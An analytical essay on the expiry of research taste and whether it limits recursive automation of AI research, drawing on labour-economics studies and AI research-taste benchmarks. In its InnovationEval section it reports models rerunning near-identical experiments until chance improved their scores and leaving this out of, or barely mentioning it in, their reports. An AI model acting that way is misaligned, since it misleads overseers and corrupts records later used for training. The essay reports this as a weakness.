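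Newcomers also take longer to become useful than they once did. In *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, the economist Benjamin Jones argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation trains for longer and becomes expert in something narrower. This burden of knowledge shifts important discoveries to later in life and from individuals to teams. In *The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States*, Matthews, Calhoun and colleagues (2011) found that 96 scientists who won Nobel Prizes between 1980 and 2010 for biomedical work had done the prizewinning research at an average age of 41. By 2008, the average scientist receiving a first grant from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, was 42.

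Longer training delays good and bad work alike, so the fact that researchers make discoveries at older ages doesn't prove that experience improves judgment. The training burden also grows only if people still need the old knowledge. Suppose training lasts six years and teaches rules of thumb at a steady pace. If the rules have a half-life of five years, about 68% of them still hold when the student finishes, but if the half-life is six months, only about 12% do. In the faster field, it would make sense to teach lasting principles first and leave current rules of thumb to the final months.

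### Careers in which skills expire

In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) measured skill obsolescence by comparing 22.7 million job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. Job advertisements are a better source than the expert guesses behind most popular estimates of a skill's half-life. They counted a skill as new if it was absent in 2007 or had become at least twenty times as frequent by 2019, and as old if it had disappeared or become at most a fifth as frequent. By 2019, 47% of computing and mathematical jobs asked for at least one new skill, compared with less than 20% in fields such as education and law.

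About 16% of the 2007 advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs listed a skill that had become obsolete by 2019. If each advertisement listed nine skills, the average for all jobs, and skills became obsolete independently, about 2% of the skills expired in those twelve years. The popular claim that skills have a half-life of 2.5 years would imply 96%. The 2% probably understates the lost value, because a skill could become much less useful before employers stopped asking for it. The lists also include general skills such as communication.

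Even so, frequent new requirements can reduce the value of experience. In Deming and Noray's model, workers get better at a task with practice but must learn each new task from scratch. In a fast-changing job, they miss much of the benefit of practice because the tasks change too soon. Consistent with this, graduates in computer science, engineering and business have their largest pay advantage over other graduates when they start work. In an earlier version of the paper, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (2018), Deming and Noray estimated that the return to applied technical degrees fell by more than half in the first decade. These graduates' pay still rose, but other graduates' pay rose faster.

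Able people also left technical jobs sooner. Workers who scored one standard deviation higher on an aptitude test were 5 percentage points more likely to have a technical job at age 24, but no more likely at 40. Deming and Noray attribute this to fast learners gaining more in careers where what they learn accumulates. So although the ablest researchers tend to stay in biomedicine, the veterans who remain in fast-changing technical work may not be the ablest people who started. Neither pattern necessarily applies to research taste, which job advertisements don't measure.

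### Breadth and depth when the pace rises

If staying too long in one field makes judgment stale, moving between fields should keep it fresh. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The Longevity of Innovation* with data on 3 million scientists. They modelled the number of fields a scientist had worked in, *F*, as *F* ∝ *N*^β, where *N* is their number of papers so far. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, had a β of 0.72. Doubling his papers therefore multiplied his number of fields by about 1.65, compared with about 1.17 for a specialised physicist with a β of 0.23.

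Among scientists with careers of at least forty years, every group became less likely to write a highly disruptive paper as their careers went on. But generalists, the quarter with the highest β, were more likely to write one at every career age. Late in their careers, they were about as likely to do so as specialists were at the start. Generalists also published fewer papers, and the share of new scientists who become generalists has fallen over the past century.

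The result depends on the disputed disruption index, which may favour generalists for a reason unrelated to judgment. When a scientist brings a method into a new field, readers there may cite the paper but not its references, which come from a literature they don't know. The paper would then score as disruptive even if it replaced no earlier work.

Evidence from mathematics suggests that depth matters more when a field speeds up. *The Pace of Change and Creative Performance*, by Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, used the collapse of the Soviet Union as a natural experiment, since it gave mathematicians elsewhere much easier access to Soviet work. Generalists performed best where change was slower, while specialists gained an advantage where it became faster. A possible reason is that only someone who knows an area well can quickly see what a new result makes possible. If so, it would be a mistake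 for an organisation to respond to faster progress by handing decisions to outsiders. It would need people who know the latest work in depth, whether recent graduates or veterans who have kept up.

### Whether a new AI model resembles a newcomer

Like a newcomer, a newly trained AI model was trained recently, and newer base models did seem to have an advantage in judging 2025 papers. But the model was trained on far more old work than a newcomer has read. A graduate student reads mainly recent papers and whatever a supervisor recommends, while a model's training text can include most of a field's literature. Most papers in a fast-growing literature are recent, so the model's training text is most current in the fastest-growing fields.

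A model also has no career or reputation to defend, but it can learn the preferences of people who do. According to Steimer, James Evans, who worked on both ageing studies, thinks well-known scholars come under pressure to return to the work that made them famous. If senior reviewers add older references to papers, the published versions used as training text include them. A model rewarded for predicting citations or journal decisions learns what current gatekeepers prefer, whether or not those preferences are sound.

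A model could also become a gatekeeper. If a laboratory used one model to rank every proposal, its researchers might stop submitting ideas they expected it to reject, much as outsiders seem to have stayed away from a star's subfield. The laboratory could replace the model more easily than a field can replace a star, but it might train the new model on records that include only projects the old one approved.

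AI may also change who makes the decisions. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists who use AI become research leaders 1.4 years earlier than those who don't. It also links AI adoption to a 22% drop in engagement between scientists, which could leave these younger leaders with fewer chances to learn from veterans. As with AI users' higher output, part of the difference may come from who chooses to adopt AI.

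### Combining judges and keeping score

Mixing newcomers and veterans helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges score proposals, and each judge's scores have a correlation of *r* with how the projects turn out and a correlation of *ρ* with the other judge's scores. The correlation between their average score and the outcomes is

*r* √(2 / (1 + *ρ*))

Two veterans who trained together, each with an accuracy *r* of 0.4, might make judgments with a correlation *ρ* of 0.8, so averaging them would raise accuracy only to 0.42. For a veteran and a newcomer with the same accuracy, *ρ* might be 0.3, and averaging would raise accuracy to 0.50. But if the newcomer's accuracy were only 0.2, an equal average would score 0.37, slightly worse than the veteran alone.

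The best remedy for stale judgment depends on its cause.

| Cause | With human judges | With AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Many years on the same topics | Move people between topics and pair them with recent entrants | Train on recent outcomes |
| Career incentives | Reward accurate forecasts, including those that count against a person's own earlier work | Don't reward a model only for predicting citations or journal decisions |
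| Gatekeeping | Reserve some money for proposals that senior staff reject | Have several different models and some people rank each proposal |
| Selection | Score individuals instead of assuming that all veterans are alike | Test a new version on later outcomes before it replaces the old one |

Veterans may also need better search tools. *Domain Experts are Essential for Creativity in the Algorithmic Age* (Lazar, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts produced 11% more creative solutions when they used algorithms designed to show them diverse information. With standard search tools, they did no better than novices. Creative solutions may not succeed, so an organisation would still have to check whether they worked.

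For a fair comparison, each judge should write down, before a project starts, the probability that it will meet a stated goal by a stated date. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the project succeeds and 0.49 if it fails, so the judge with the lowest average is the most accurate. Slow projects need later dates, or the scores will favour judges who prefer quick results.

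Few organisations could use such scores to learn which group to trust before conditions changed again. Suppose newcomers and veterans disagree about a quarter of projects, and newcomers are right in 60% of those cases. An organisation would need about 194 disagreements to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At 20 projects a year, that would take about 39 years. If newcomers were right 75% of the time, it would need about 29 disagreements, which would take about six years. Until an organisation has evidence of a large difference, giving both groups a roughly equal say is a sensible default.

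The organisation learns only from the projects it runs, so it also has to run a random selection of those that one group favours and the other rejects.

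## Judging whether expiry limits recursive research automation

Expiry will probably not stop AI systems from speeding up AI research, because companies replace their models much faster than research taste has gone out of date so far. It could slow these systems considerably if research became ten or more times as fast while models still took months to learn from recent results. The choice of problems is the least certain part, because its outcomes take longest to arrive and most models still do worse than human experts in the few tests that exist.

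### How the AI Futures Model treats taste

In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released the AI Futures Model, which models how quickly AI could automate AI research. In the model, AI systems first take over a company's coding, and later the work of choosing experiments and learning from them. Research effort is taste, meaning skill at that later work, multiplied by the number of experiments the company can run. Once AI does all the coding, better coding adds little because computing power limits the number of experiments. Most further acceleration then has to come from better taste.

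Effective compute is the computing power that goes into training a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Let *g* be the number of times taste doubles with each doubling of effective compute. Ideas also get harder to find, so let *b* be the number of times research effort must double, over the same interval, just to keep progress at its old pace. If the company gets no new chips, each doubling of effective compute multiplies the pace of progress by

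2^(*g* − *b*)

Suppose *b* is 1. If *g* is 1.3, each doubling makes progress 23% faster, so the next doubling takes less time than the last. If *g* is 0.8, each doubling makes progress 13% slower. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it a "taste-only singularity" when *g* is larger than *b* and improvements in taste are enough to keep progress accelerating. In December 2025, the model's estimate of its probability was 38%.

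The AI Futures Model has no term for expiry. In the model, research taste rises with effective compute and never falls, which implicitly assumes that everything a system has learned about choosing experiments stays true. The model also averages taste across a company's researchers, although the few people who set research directions probably have a disproportionate influence.

### Measuring experimental taste directly

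Until Jaffe and Sherburn published TasteVal in October 2026, forecasters had to rely on expert judgment to estimate the growth of research taste. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results but writes no code. A second AI system, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiments, so a model can't score well just by programming well. The eight tasks include selecting training text, fine-tuning models and predicting human preferences. Each attempt can use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours.

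Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coder and the same budget. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. To compare a model with the expert, Jaffe and Sherburn took the worse of the two final scores and measured how much computing each had needed to reach it. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

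Of the 20 models, Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier has recently been rising faster, while final scores have kept improving at a steady, much slower rate. These trends are compatible because scores improve slowly late in a run, so a model that is only slightly better throughout can reach the expert's final score in half the time.

TasteVal also provides little evidence about how well taste works after a change of research regime. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either. Both groups mostly combined existing methods, the kind of work in which judgment from the current regime should be most reliable.

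Jaffe and Sherburn then put their result into the AI Futures Model. They found that taste had doubled with every 4.6-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index since December 2025, while Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 implied a doubling about every 8 points. In the model, the faster rate raised the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligent AI from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The calculation assumes that the recent trend continues and the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast.

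### Adding expiry to the forecast

Expiry does the most damage if each new model is more capable but learns nothing from recent outcomes, because the losses then add up from one model to the next. If expiry halves taste *x* times for each doubling of effective compute, the pace of progress changes by a factor of 2^(*g* − *b* − *x*) per doubling, so taste has to improve faster to keep progress accelerating.

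The same subtraction works on the capability index. If taste doubles every 4.6 points and halves every *H* points, it doubles overall every 1/(1/4.6 − 1/*H*) points. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so multiplying a half-life in years by 14 converts it to points.

| Half-life of taste, at 14 points a year | Half-life in index points | Points per doubling of taste, after expiry |
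|---|---|---|
| Never expires | – | 4.6 |
| 5 years | 70 | 4.9 |
| 2.5 years | 35 | 5.3 |
| 9 months | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| 6 months | 7 | 13.4 |

A half-life of several years hardly changes the forecast. TasteVal's margin of error, from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, matters much more. Only a half-life of about nine months would cancel the effect of TasteVal's faster rate and bring the chance of a taste-only singularity back to roughly 51%. The half-life of a set of heuristics is an imperfect substitute for the time taste takes to lose half its value, since a few rules may account for most of the value. But the gap between nine months and several years leaves room for a good deal of error.

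A faster field would not change these figures if progress causes all the expiry. If everything moved ten times as fast, a half-life of five years would shrink to six months, but the index would rise by 140 points a year, so the half-life would still be 70 points. Speed becomes a problem only when some part of relearning does not speed up with the rest.

### Whether new models bring recent experience

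New models have replaced old ones quickly enough to keep expiry small. On Epoch AI's index, recent leaders held the top spot for a median of about seven weeks. If taste has a half-life of 2.5 years, it loses about 4% of its value in that time. The age of a model's knowledge at release matters more. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, came out eight months after its training data ended, and taste would lose 17% of its value in eight months.

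That delay becomes expensive if it stays the same while the field speeds up. Suppose taste has a half-life of five years at the old pace, and a model's experience is always *a* years old when the model uses it. If a laboratory would move at *P* times the old pace with perfectly fresh taste, its actual pace *p* satisfies

*p* = *P* × 2^(−*pa*/5)

| Pace with fresh taste | Actual pace if experience is 1 month old | Actual pace if experience is 8 months old |
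|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 23 | 11 |
| 100 | 54 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 159 | 36 |

When experience is eight months old, a laboratory that could otherwise move at 100 times the old pace manages only 18 times, and one that could otherwise move at 1,000 times manages 36. Progress keeps speeding up as ability improves, but each further improvement adds less. The calculation is too pessimistic at the highest speeds, because outdated judgment seldom does worse than choosing at random. By the same calculation, the first laboratory would triple its pace, from 18 to 54 times the old pace, if it put last month's results into its models' context or fine-tuned the models on them.

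It is less clear whether new models bring recent experience or just more ability. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers made a training script run faster with the help of a randomly assigned model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A more able model can do better on a fixed task like this without knowing what the field learned recently. The same is true of TasteVal's tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn designed so that solutions to similar problems would not transfer.

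Epoch AI's InnovationEval comes closer to separating the two. Owen reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time, and no internet access, to invent a better way to train a language model after pretraining. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, after adjusting for how much its method slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved none.

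Newer models, unlike the first two, had probably read the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on part of SDPO, but it fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 could not match the published result even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Recent knowledge seems to have helped, but stale taste was not the main obstacle, because the models also struggled to carry out an idea they knew had worked. One technique is a small sample, though, and Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with others.

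InnovationEval also found that Fable 5 and Sol reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its report, and Sol did not mention it at all. A company that trained its next model on such reports would teach it that useless methods work. Jaffe and Sherburn found a milder version of this weakness in Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment, whereas their strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any smaller improvement. Automated research could therefore produce many new outcomes that are of little use for relearning taste.

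### Tests of choosing what to study

Models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing, a skill TasteVal doesn't test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that another researcher would agree about which proposal was better 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

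Even that 60% may be luck. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will often score anywhere from 40% to 60%. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would probably have scored about 60%. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at other work.

The researchers and Fable 5 may both have had too little time to think. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 used few words of reasoning and could not search the web. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. The labels record which proposals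 experts preferred, not how the projects turned out, so if the experts' judgment were out of date, a model with better judgment would score worse.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) separated the choice of a question from the design of the study. In their test, SnyderBench, models propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. As examples of good taste, they gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared each model's proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which were which.

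The graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but since January 2026 they have preferred the designs of almost every leading model. The models' questions have improved much less. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, gives OpenAI's Astra 6.2 a 93% success rate on design. On questions, no OpenAI model exceeded 50%, Astra 6.2 did worse than some cheaper models, and only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was clearly ahead of Snyder.

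Snyder published many of these papers decades ago. If taste in questions expired quickly in political science, his questions should have looked dated next to those from 2026. But the papers were highly cited, so their questions had already proved unusually durable, and the graders had to imagine that nobody yet knew the answers. The human graders also did not consistently agree about which questions were good. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a question partly because a person chose to ask it. In that case, better judgment would not be enough for a model to win.

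IdeaTaste seems to show the opposite. Zhong and colleagues found that models matched the broad directions of human research but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, a model can match broad directions by writing thousands of proposals that cover most of a field's topics, without being able to tell which topics matter. SnyderBench instead tests whether a model can judge if a single question is worth answering.

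Recursive research automation may not sustain itself if people have to keep choosing the problems. Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which progress sustains itself if better AI improves research enough to produce further gains without extra hardware. With AI in charge of every experiment, progress sustained itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, it did so only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Weak taste in problems could therefore hold back recursive research automation even if that taste never went out of date.

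### The ceiling set by computing power

Many sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to limit automated research long before stale judgment does. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson states their argument with a formula that economists use for the output of factories:

pace = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is computing power, *L* is the amount of thinking that people and AI systems put into research, and both equal 1 today. The number ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, so the pace cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ). In one estimate for American manufacturing, ρ is about −0.4, which gives a ceiling of 2^2.5, or about 6 times the pace of early 2025, when Davidson was writing. If ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 2^5, or about 30. Across the economic estimates that Davidson mentions,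 the ceiling ranges from 2 to about 100.

He gives several reasons to doubt the lower ceilings. Economists usually estimate ρ where the ratio of labour to machinery varies by only a factor of two, but automation could multiply the amount of thinking in AI research by many thousands. Their estimates also cover additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Bottlenecks also weaken over the long run, as firms find ways to use more labour with the same equipment, and AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. Finally, a company needs only one route to better AI that isn't limited by computing power.

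Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. His objections to the factory estimates are strong, but they show only that ρ for AI research is unknown. His own range depends largely on his view that a ceiling below 10 is implausible. He formed that view by talking to AI researchers and thinking through what they could do with unlimited help.

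Expiry and the computing ceiling affect each other. If doubling taste is as good as doubling the computing power for experiments, as Jaffe and Sherburn define it, then taste multiplies *K*. Doubling taste would raise the ceiling from 6 to 12, and losing half of it would lower the ceiling from 6 to 3. But a low ceiling also keeps the field slow, so taste lasts longer. In the earlier table, eight-month-old experience reduces a pace of 6 by about a third and a pace of 30 by almost two thirds. Expiry therefore slows research modestly further if the sceptics are right about computing power, but it could become one of the main limits if Davidson is right, unless laboratories also find ways to relearn faster.

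### Whether good problems need slow contact with the world

Some people think that no amount of computing can keep taste in problems up to date, because good problems come only from slow contact with the world. A doctor learns which side effects make patients stop taking a drug by treating patients for years. An engineer learns what a product lacks by watching people use it. Reed makes this kind of argument about drone designs and business strategies. On this view, automated research would use up its existing stock of good problems and then have to wait for new ones.

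In one of TasteVal's extra experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks to tell the models that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated, and the models could not check their progress against it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion, though with only four tasks chance could explain either drop. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it predicted the hidden test would contain, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, which was often a poor guide to the real score. Opus 5.0 built better substitutes for the missing feedback, but the lack of real feedback still seems to have lowered performance.

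The view is most convincing for research whose value depends on patients, customers or voters. It is weaker for AI research, where researchers study computer programs they can observe at any hour. AI companies also learn from what their users do, and a popular product can attract a great many users within days. Some problems in AI research come from slower experience, such as seeing how an organisation changes after a year of relying on AI. But even if all feedback about problems arrived at a fixed rate, research would not stop. In the model of taste as a stock, progress still grew as the square root of the number of experiments.

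### A checklist for three fields

Five questions help to judge how much expiry will matter in a particular field.

1. Do informative outcomes speed up as much as the field does?
2. Do they arrive well within the half-life of the judgment they test?
3. Are they clear enough to learn from?
4. Do models learn from them promptly, including from the failures?
5. Can extra experiments make up for poor choices?

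If the answers to the first four questions are yes, expiry hardly affects the loop. If some are no but extra experiments can compensate, expiry slows it. Research stops accelerating only if taste expires so fast that new models can't improve it enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, and extra experiments don't help either. Even in that case, research would continue.

| Question | Language-model training | Drug development | AI safety research |
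|---|---|---|---|
| Do outcomes speed up with the field? | Mostly, except perhaps for the largest runs | No, for trials in patients | Only for faults that researchers can measure today |
| Do they arrive in time? | Yes, within hours to months | Only if judgment lasts for many years | Often not, for risks from future systems |
| Are they clear? | Usually, if someone repeats the experiments | Yes, for large trials | Often not, since experts disagree |
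| Do models learn from them promptly? | They can, if the records are honest | Only after the trials end | Only where there is an outcome to learn from |
| Can extra experiments compensate? | Yes, until computing power runs out | In the laboratory, but not in trials | Only where a test gives a clear answer |
| Likely effect of expiry | Very small now, larger at ten times the pace | Slows progress | Slows progress, and could stop acceleration in the choice of problems |

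In language-model training, about 93% of heuristics with a half-life of 2.5 years would still hold at the end of a three-month training run. Expiry would matter even less at Google DeepMind if its research has not sped up significantly, as Google reported in October 2026. Expiry could matter more if research moved much faster, especially if only the largest training runs show which ideas work.

Drug development is not part of the loop, because a better drug doesn't produce a better AI system. If judgment about which drugs to test has a half-life of five years, much of it expires during a four-year trial, and nearly all of it would if biology moved ten times as fast and trials still took four years. Companies could screen many more compounds in the laboratory, but each poor choice of what to test in patients would still waste years. Expiry would therefore delay the medical benefits of faster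 AI without slowing AI research.

AI safety research has the worst mismatch between drift and feedback. Each new generation of AI systems can change which safety problems matter, so safety judgment goes out of date at the pace of AI development, but much of the feedback doesn't speed up with it. Baig and colleagues mention work that depends on forecasts of future systems' risks, which nobody can check until those systems exist, and work on detecting deception, which requires knowing what a model believes. Judgment about how to train more capable models gets quick and plentiful feedback. Expiry could therefore leave recursive research automation running at nearly full speed while the research meant to keep it safe falls further behind.
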